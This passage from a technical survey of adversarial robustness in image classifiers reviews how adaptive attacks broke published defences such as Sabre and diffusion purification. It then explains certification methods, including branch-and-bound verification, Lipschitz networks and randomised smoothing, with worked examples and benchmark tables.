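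Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and the detector together by merging them into one classifier with an extra label, "adversarial", whose logit is the highest exactly when the detector fires. Any ordinary targeted attack on the merged classifier then evades the detector as well. This approach failed against a detector that switches off random neurons and checks whether the answers agree. That detector still caught 60% of the examples. Its score was built from probabilities, so no single constant c worked, the same problem cross-entropy had caused in the minimum-norm attack. Carlini and Wagner switched to a loss summed over many random versions of the network and succeeded 98% of the time.

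That detector still made attacks harder, requiring changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". Against tailored attacks, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two forced noticeably larger changes only on simple handwritten digits. One team's detector looked for unusual statistical components, but it worked on the digits only because border pixels in that dataset are almost always exactly zero and the attacks of the time changed them, a difference that disappeared on CIFAR-10.

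A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

Defences kept failing after adaptive testing became common. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested adaptively. They got past every one while staying within the budgets the designers had claimed. The table gives examples from the 2018 and 2020 studies. Budgets differ between rows.

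| Defence | Reported accuracy (%) | After the new attack (%) | Why the original test fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | 80 | 30 | Weak attack on the discrete encoding |
| Diverse ensemble (2020) | 48 | 0 | Ten small steps, too few to converge |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 50 | 0.16 | Local gradients of a jagged loss surface |
| Error-correcting ensemble (2020) | 57 | 5 | No adaptive test |
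| Asymmetrical adversarial training (2020) | 30 | 11 | A loss that tried to fool every detector |
| Mixup inference (2020) | 57 | 43.9 | An average of examples from non-adaptive attacks |

Tuning and repeating an existing attack removed most of the diverse ensemble's accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repetitions lowered it to 7%. A newer attack removed the remaining 7%.

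Other tests failed because the attacker's loss poorly reflected whether the attack would succeed. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each label its own detector and uses only the one for the label that the classifier returns. The designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, which is harder than fooling the one in use. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if raising it always makes the attack stronger, and an attack with an inconsistent loss can fail even if it optimises that loss perfectly.

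Training on a weak attack can also make a network less robust. A network trained on the weak attack for thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy, less than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training. Adding k-winners-take-all, which sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, also made an adversarially trained network less robust. The attack on it smoothed the gradient by averaging across 20,000 small random changes to the image, although the defence itself is not random.

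The adaptive attacks in these studies did not reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. In the last row of the table, the final accuracy is slightly above 42.5%, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model without mixup inference. ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs them, kept 15% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that its network had become somewhat robust.

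### Sabre: one line of code, twice

Defences kept making the same mistakes after these studies. Sabre, a defence presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of their evaluation code, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

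The line wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, which is meant to repair unusable gradients. The filter's gradient was already usable, and the wrapper replaced it with a worse one.

In reply, the designers added a rounding step that the original publication had not described. They gave the step a gradient, but it was negative almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini then added a BPDA wrapper, and attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 100% of the time against a model he had trained with the published code. The designers said CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment, but they had not supplied it when Carlini wrote.

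Sabre's original results contained clear warnings. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, yet Sabre's reported accuracy was about 93%. On a speech dataset, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The designers explained that the filter removes more noise when there is more of it, but robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, whatever the filter does. On the grey pictures, they replied that an attack is not guaranteed to find the adversarial examples that exist. This is why accuracy under a fixed attack can be higher than robust accuracy.

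All this happened because Sabre's designers had misunderstood the term "adaptive attack". They took it to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and left attacks designed against Sabre for future work.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere": persuasive pictures

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", gives a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It was convincing because its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was about 62%, and because attacks with no size limit produced perturbations that looked like the target class, as attacks on robust models often do.

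*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows how the defence's accuracy on 100 test images fell as the attacks were strengthened. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. The rule for combining the layers' predictions was obscuring the gradient, so the attackers replaced it with a simple average, computed adversarial examples on the modified model and transferred them to the real one, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%. More steps, more random draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%, and adding a second attack lowered it to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%.

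Recognisable perturbations therefore do not show that a model is robust, and ME-Net had produced them too. A sample of 100 pictures leaves an uncertainty of a few percentage points, far too little for the original claim to hold.

The first version of the attackers' code also had a bug, which Fort found. The code ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so perturbations grew to ten times the allowed size. The revised PGD attack saves its pictures to disk, and a separate program checks them against the originals and the unmodified defence.

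### Diffusion purification: bad gradients and single draws

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) traces the method's apparent robustness to two errors.

One problem was that attackers computed the gradients incorrectly. The full computation does not fit in memory, so attackers store parts of it and recompute the rest. Kassis and colleagues found that some existing implementations averaged too few random draws, and that others could recompute the denoising at slightly different time steps because of rounding. In some versions of the defence, the original picture guides the denoising, and none of the implementations included this effect in the gradients. Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and scored one purified copy per picture,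 as earlier studies had done. This lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.11% to 48.05% for DiffPure, and from 24.53% to 19.53% for GDMP, a guided version.

The other error was scoring a randomised defence on a single draw. Each purified copy is different, so an attacker who can resubmit a picture gets several chances. If a defence classifies a given picture correctly 93% of the time, ten independent tries will produce at least one error 52% of the time. When one misclassified copy out of ten counted as a success, a standard attack with corrected gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.19% and GDMP's to 7.03%. Those figures are not comparable with the 62.11%. The test is also harsh, since the attack draws ten fresh copies at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. It is a fair model of an attack on a spam filter that lets a sender keep retrying, but it understates accuracy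 when the attacker has only one try.

Kassis and colleagues suggest purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote. With ten copies, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy and GDMP 16.8% under the standard attack, so purification provides some robustness, though much less than adversarial training. Kassis and colleagues also reduced majority-vote accuracy to nearly zero with another attack, but that attack limits how different the image looks and sets no norm budget, so the result does not refute a claim of norm-bounded robustness.

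A newer variant, MimicDiffusion, generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Earlier gradient code left out this guidance path. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy was 92.67%, but with the path included in the gradient, its accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 copies.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Evaluators can look for signs of many of these errors. The table combines checks from Athalye and colleagues, the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, and later work.

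| What a sound evaluation should show | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Attacks with many steps succeed more often than one-step attacks | The search gets stuck near its start |
| White-box attacks beat attacks without gradients, on almost every picture | Obfuscated gradients |
| 10,000 or more random perturbations succeed less often than the white-box attack | Obfuscated gradients |
| Success rises with the budget and reaches 100% without a limit | A stuck search or an unsuitable loss |
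| Doubling the number of steps does not raise success | An attack that stopped too early |
| The gradient exists and is not zero | Shattered gradients, which call for BPDA |
| The loss barely changes under tiny random shifts | Randomness or a jagged surface, which call for averaging |
| The attack returns the best picture it found, not the last one | A bug in the attack code |
| Examples that fool the attacker's simplified model also fool the full defence | A simplified model that omits something important |
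| The same attack breaks the model with the defence removed | A broken attack |
| The attack finds adversarial examples that the evaluator has planted | An attack too weak for this model |

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six of these checks into automatic measurements. To test for a jagged surface, for example, the program samples 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 of the picture and raises an alarm if the loss differs by 10% or more on average. It also raises an alarm if the last ten steps of the attack still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The check on returned pictures exposed a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the final picture even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

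Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences and checked for signs that the attack was not working properly. They found at least one sign for each defence, and none for an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. The signs also indicated what to repair in the attack. Accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, which makes the gradient numerically unstable, once the attack used the logits. For a defence that compresses pictures as JPEG files, accuracy fell from 74% to 1% after they added BPDA and changed the attack's goal. Each test used 100 pictures.

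These warning signs can also be hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues examined six further defences, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard, and found that attacks with no size limit failed on some pictures for all six. They judged the published robustness figures unreliable. Yet the later test with 17 attacks barely lowered the figures for ten leading models. Evidently, an attack can fail on some pictures even with no size limit and still estimate robustness fairly accurately within the usual limit.

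The most direct way to test an attack is to plant adversarial examples and see whether it finds them, because the evaluator knows they exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this by keeping the network but replacing its last layer with one that separates two artificial classes, arranged so that an image of the other class always lies within the perturbation budget. The paper also measures how often random guessing finds the planted examples, to make sure that the task is not trivial. An attack that cannot find them is too weak to provide much evidence about the real defence. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this test only 60% of the time.

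However, Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass every check on their list, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not. Evaluators can also follow the list selectively. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist, including its demand for adaptive attacks, but then measures robustness with AutoAttack, which is a fixed test. That may be enough for models with ordinary gradients.

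### Does adaptive testing depend too much on the tester?

A designer could fairly object that adaptive testing has no end, because no number of failed attacks can prove a defence robust. The result also depends on the attacker's skill and effort, so different attackers will report different figures for the same model. Defences that faced different attackers therefore cannot be ranked, whereas a fixed test at least subjects every defence to the same attacks.

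Defences that stop fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones partly because a model is robust only if no attack within the budget works, and a test that stops at a convenient point doesn't measure that. The skill needed to build an adaptive attack doesn't seem to be very rare either. Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques for all thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. One defence, a generative classifier, combined several models, four losses and a detector. The attackers noticed that only one of the losses had much influence on the answer, so they targeted it, matched the scores of ordinary pictures to get past the detector, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

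According to Carlini and colleagues, the attackers in the 2018 study spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Published code and trained models remove most of that work. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without code, whereas the designers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study supplied it.

The objection is right about comparison, though, and here automated testing has a real advantage. It is cheap and repeatable, and it catches the crudest errors. Auto-PGD alone reduced the diverse ensemble to 0%, because it adjusts its own step size. Automation can also choose better attack code, as Cinà and colleagues do with *AttackBench*. Even so, the figures from Pintor and colleagues show how far a fixed program can miss:

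| Defence | Original test (%) | Auto-PGD, better of two losses (%) | Repaired attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 1 |

The program matched the repaired attack on the first two defences but did worse on the rest. For JPEG compression it had no gradient to follow, so Pintor and colleagues could only compute examples on the undefended model and transfer them. They could detect failures automatically, but found it hard to automate the choice of a new loss or a better approximation of the defence. AutoAttack had already been tested on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study, and on two of them it succeeded only partially, while Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. It also cannot run directly on many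 defences, such as those that reject suspicious inputs.

Automated tests therefore make sense as an entry requirement, so that only defences that pass them go on to face an adaptive attack. The designers should attempt the first adaptive attack themselves and report what they tried and why they think it failed. Reviewers can also find errors in the reported results without running an attack. When Carlini gave GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, the 2019 checklist and screenshots of Sabre's results and pointed it to the relevant passages, it identified both impossible figures.

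The best evidence for an empirical defence is that capable people with the code, the weights and a reason to break it have tried for years and failed. Adversarial training has that record, but only a proof could rule out a better attack.

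## Can a proof replace the test?

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a model's answer on a particular input. For a classifier f, an input x, a norm and a budget ε, it establishes that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The proof does not depend on any particular attack, so it covers future attacks as well as known ones. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. This is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy.

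Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a budget, and either proves robustness or returns "unknown". A complete verifier also produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust. Other methods take only the classifier and the input, and return a radius within which the prediction cannot change.

### Exact verification

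Most work on verification concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z), so it is either active (it returns z) or inactive (it returns 0). If every unit's state were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and finding the lowest score in an L-infinity ball would be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But if k units can switch state inside the ball, there are up to 2^k combinations to check, which is about 10^15 for k = 50.

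Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to avoid most of these combinations in *Reluplex* (2017). Their solver leaves the state of each unit open and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. The number of cases can still explode in the worst case, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes. Katz's team tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 45 networks have five inputs and 300 units each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In that competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

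Katz and colleagues also proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The unit max(0, c − a − b) returns 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, the units sum to zero exactly when every clause holds.

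The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so a second sum rules those out. For each input x, it adds x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some choice of inputs makes both sums zero. An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time, and no known method does that. The result concerns the worst case, so many networks may still be easy to verify.

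### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

A cheaper method computes a range for every unit and gives up exactness. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.75.

It returns "cat" when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.25. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can move each input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network:

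1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score is at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.15.

The bound is negative, so the method returns "unknown", even though no attack within the budget can succeed. The method combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these can't occur together, because h₁ is 0.8 only when both inputs are 0.4, and h₂ is 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.6. In a deep network, this slack in the bound tends to build up from layer to layer.

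Interval bounds are more useful during training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) explains that PGD underestimates the worst loss in the ball, while interval bounds overestimate it. Training a network to lower the overestimate makes it easier to verify afterwards. Although tighter bounds exist, training with loose interval bounds currently produces the best networks of this kind. The leading methods blend the two estimates. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises α times the interval loss plus (1 − α) times the PGD loss. The blend is not guaranteed to overestimate the worst loss, so a verifier has to supply the proof after training.

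### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Interval bounds discard the link between a unit and the inputs. Linear relaxation keeps it by enclosing each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Substituting this into the score gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85.

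The right-hand side has a minimum of −0.05, when both inputs are 0.4. This is closer to the true value than −0.15, but it is still not a proof.

Splitting on the uncertain unit completes the proof. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer "cat" is certified.

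Branch and bound repeats this on larger networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes the basic step, which splits a problem into one case for each state of a ReLU. The verifier drops every case whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the others until none is left, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. The best-known tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors. It tightens the bounds by tuning its relaxation with gradient ascent (the α part) and builds the conditions from each split into the bounds (the β part).

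α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, whose results its organisers presented in July. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each incorrect answer, and every benchmark then counted equally towards the total. The table shows the first four places in the main track, which had 3,373 questions, and the ninth.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled in all |
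|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, a standard attack evidently finds most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks, and it is harder to prove that none exist.

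The winner settled 94% of the questions, but many of the networks were small. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 questions about them.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Branch and bound can take many minutes per picture. A network whose logits have a known Lipschitz constant L gives a certificate after a single forward pass. If the highest logit leads the next one by a margin m, the lead can shrink by at most √2·L per unit of L2 distance (one logit falls while the other rises), so the answer cannot change within

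radius = m / (√2·L).

Ordinary convolutional networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows a useful value for it. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper limit, but it is usually far too high. For example, 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give about a million. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. A large margin alone does not show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 picture is 10.2 but falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. On the same picture, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

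Designers therefore hold each layer's constant at 1. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so its constant is exactly 1. There are three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty in the loss pulls them towards orthogonality, but they end up only close to it.
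- A formula turns free parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
- The optimiser moves along the set of orthogonal matrices and never leaves it.

The network must also learn large margins, or its certificates will be valid but tiny.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the optimiser approach. They also replaced convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain, with an operation that shifts some features to neighbouring positions and leaves lengths unchanged. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this type had 32 million or fewer.

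A Lipschitz penalty on sampled points gives no certificate. Khan and colleagues penalised violations of the Lipschitz constraint between training images and randomly perturbed copies. On handwritten digits, their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy under a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. They call this robustness empirical because the constraint can fail at points that nobody sampled.

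### Randomised smoothing

All the methods so far need access to the inside of the network. Randomised smoothing treats it as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is present:

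g(x) = the label c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. Let p be the probability of the most common label. If p is above one half, g returns the same label everywhere within the L2 radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the theorem about spheres.

The proof tracks q, the probability that f returns the label on a noisy copy of the current point. For any f, Φ⁻¹(q) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, because the noise blurs every sharp boundary. It starts at Φ⁻¹(p), and moving the input a distance r can lower it by at most r/σ. The label keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(q) stays above zero, so it is safe for every r below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). The worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's direction. If the runner-up's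 probability p_B is also known, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is larger when the remaining votes are spread over several labels.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, and the L2 radius is about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
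2. Classify a large, fresh batch and count how often the candidate comes up. (Reusing the first batch would favour labels that were lucky in it.)
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit for p, which overstates p with a probability of at most, say, 0.1%.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius for that limit. Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius about 1.14. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the limit falls to about 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of only 3.8σ, or 1.9 here. The guarantee is also probabilistic, since a small share of certificates may be wrong because of unlucky sampling.

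The radius R is an L2 distance. Changing all d input values by e has an L2 length of e√d, so the certificate covers an L-infinity budget of R/√d. For a radius of 1.16, that is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, short of the usual 8/255. On ImageNet it is about 0.8/255, less than a single step of a colour value. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take an L2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

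Noise also makes images harder for the base classifier to classify, so researchers now put a denoiser in front of it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models as highly effective for this. Diffusion purification has similar components, and it lost much of its apparent robustness when attacks used corrected gradients. In smoothing, however, the Gaussian noise and the counted vote support a proof, which better gradients cannot invalidate. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the added noise, so the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. Training the classifier against this error gave the best L2 certified accuracies at the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

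The sampling takes enough computation to limit how many images an evaluation can cover. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, ran certification on 250 ImageNet images. With a sample of that size, a certified accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

### Certified accuracy beside attack-based figures

The table gives recent results for proofs without a probabilistic step. The L-infinity rows come from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues and show networks trained with MTL-IBP and checked by α,β-CROWN. The L2 rows show the largest networks from Hu and colleagues. The last column gives results for adversarially trained networks tested with attacks in the same norm.

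| Dataset, norm and budget | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Attack-based, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | none at this budget |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 93.68 / 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 | none at this budget |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 95.51 / 87.28 (budget 0.5) |
| ImageNet, L2 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | none in this norm |
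| ImageNet, L2 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | none in this norm |

At 8/255, the certified figure is less than half the attack-based one. Loose proofs explain little of this gap, because the verifier left only 1.34% of the test pictures undecided. The network's robust accuracy therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, and a better proof could raise the certified figure by at most 1.34 points. For this network, the proof has practically replaced the test. The network is less robust than the best adversarially trained ones because making it provable reduced its accuracy so much.

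At 2/255, however, a wider version of the network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, lower than that of the narrower network in the table. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, so the wider network's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, while the narrower network's is at most 72.62%. These figures don't show which network is more robust.

The L2 comparison on CIFAR-10 understates the gap, since the attack-based budget is larger than the certified one.

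### Can the costs come down?

Certification takes computing time and lowers accuracy. In the tests behind the L-infinity rows, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per picture on six networks. It failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases, and those alone took about 35 days of computing. Transformers are also difficult to certify because attention, their core operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

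Hu and colleagues argue that scale will help, as it has elsewhere in machine learning. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making their network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers added nothing. Training on generated images helped more, raising one network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.3% to 54.9% at a radius of 0.42. Brau and colleagues are more cautious about data. They cite Prach and Lampert, who measured a gain of about 5% certified accuracy each time the training set doubled, and each doubling requires twice as much new data as the last.

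Better tuning can also improve accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy that each interval-based method could reach. Many published settings were poorly tuned, and the new ones beat them on both measures. They also found that newer methods had improved on older ones by less than their designers reported, especially at larger budgets.

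Verifiers are getting easier to build. Wehbe and Bak used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to write Vibecheck in two months, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

### When the code does not match the mathematics

A certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but computers round numbers and programs have bugs. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, but an attack found many adversarial examples within that distance.

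Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which causes a similar error because it approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes L too small, so the certified radius, which is the margin divided by √2·L, is too large. If the true constant is 1.25 and the estimate is 1, the radius is 25% too large. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this error.

Such errors are hard to catch, as the verification competition shows. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, although many of these were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. The winner's only such answer came on a benchmark that its own team had designed, with hidden counterexamples, to expose unsound verifiers. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer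 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but that does not show that the extra proofs are sound.

Rounding makes even counterexamples less certain. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the stated limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly.

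Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Tobler and colleagues went further for Lipschitz networks and formally verified the certifier itself. Until such tools are standard, attacks remain a useful check on certificates, because a single adversarial example inside a certified radius shows that the code has an error.

### A stable answer can be wrong

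A certificate covers only the norm and radius in its statement. Certificates can use other distances, and Brau and colleagues mention a Lipschitz method for text that certifies robustness to a number of character or word edits. Someone still has to choose the distance before proving anything.

The proof shows that the answer stays the same within that distance, but not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a dog for a cat, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby picture. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes because test pictures are labelled, but pictures in actual use are not, so the mistakes can't be excluded there.

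The perturbation budget can also be too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes within 8/255 alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows. A certificate that covers such a change guarantees the original label even though that label is now wrong. Ruling this out would require knowing the true label of every picture within the budget, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current method comes close to certifying correctness.

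## Does robustness carry over to attacks nobody trained for?

A new attack can defeat a defence in two ways. It may search the allowed set of changes better than earlier attacks did, or it may use changes from outside that set. Testing with adaptive attacks makes it less likely that a better search will succeed, and a valid certificate rules that out. Neither covers changes outside the set, such as a rotation or a pattern painted on a wall. Robustness carries over to such changes to some extent, but a model's score in the norm it was trained for is a poor predictor of how much.

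### From one norm to another

Scionis and colleagues attacked every model in several norms, regardless of which norm it was trained for. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the lower of the results from AutoAttack and their largest ensemble. The perturbation budgets are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity.

| Model | Trained for | L1 (%) | L2 (%) | L-infinity (%) |
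|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, ResNet-18 | L-infinity | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 | L2 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Jiang | L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.5 |
| Zhong | L0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 |

The ResNet-18 trained for L-infinity keeps 57.4% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and almost none against L1 attacks. With an L1 budget of 12, an attacker can move a dozen colour values from one end of their range to the other, whereas L-infinity training changes each value by no more than a few steps. The L0 model learned to resist large changes to a few pixels, but it fails against tiny changes spread over the whole picture.

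Models that score almost the same in one norm can differ widely in others. Two ImageNet models trained for L-infinity score 45.2% and 46.0% in that norm at a budget of 4/255. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 40, the first scores 8.1% and the second 36.0%. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 3, they score 4.8% and 25.6%.

### What training on several norms costs

The obvious response is to train on several norms at once. The usual measure is union accuracy, which *RAMP* (2024) defines as robustness to every perturbation in the union of the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls. It cannot exceed the lowest of the three single-norm accuracies, and it may be far lower. If a model has 60% accuracy under each norm but misclassifies different images under each, its union accuracy could be zero.

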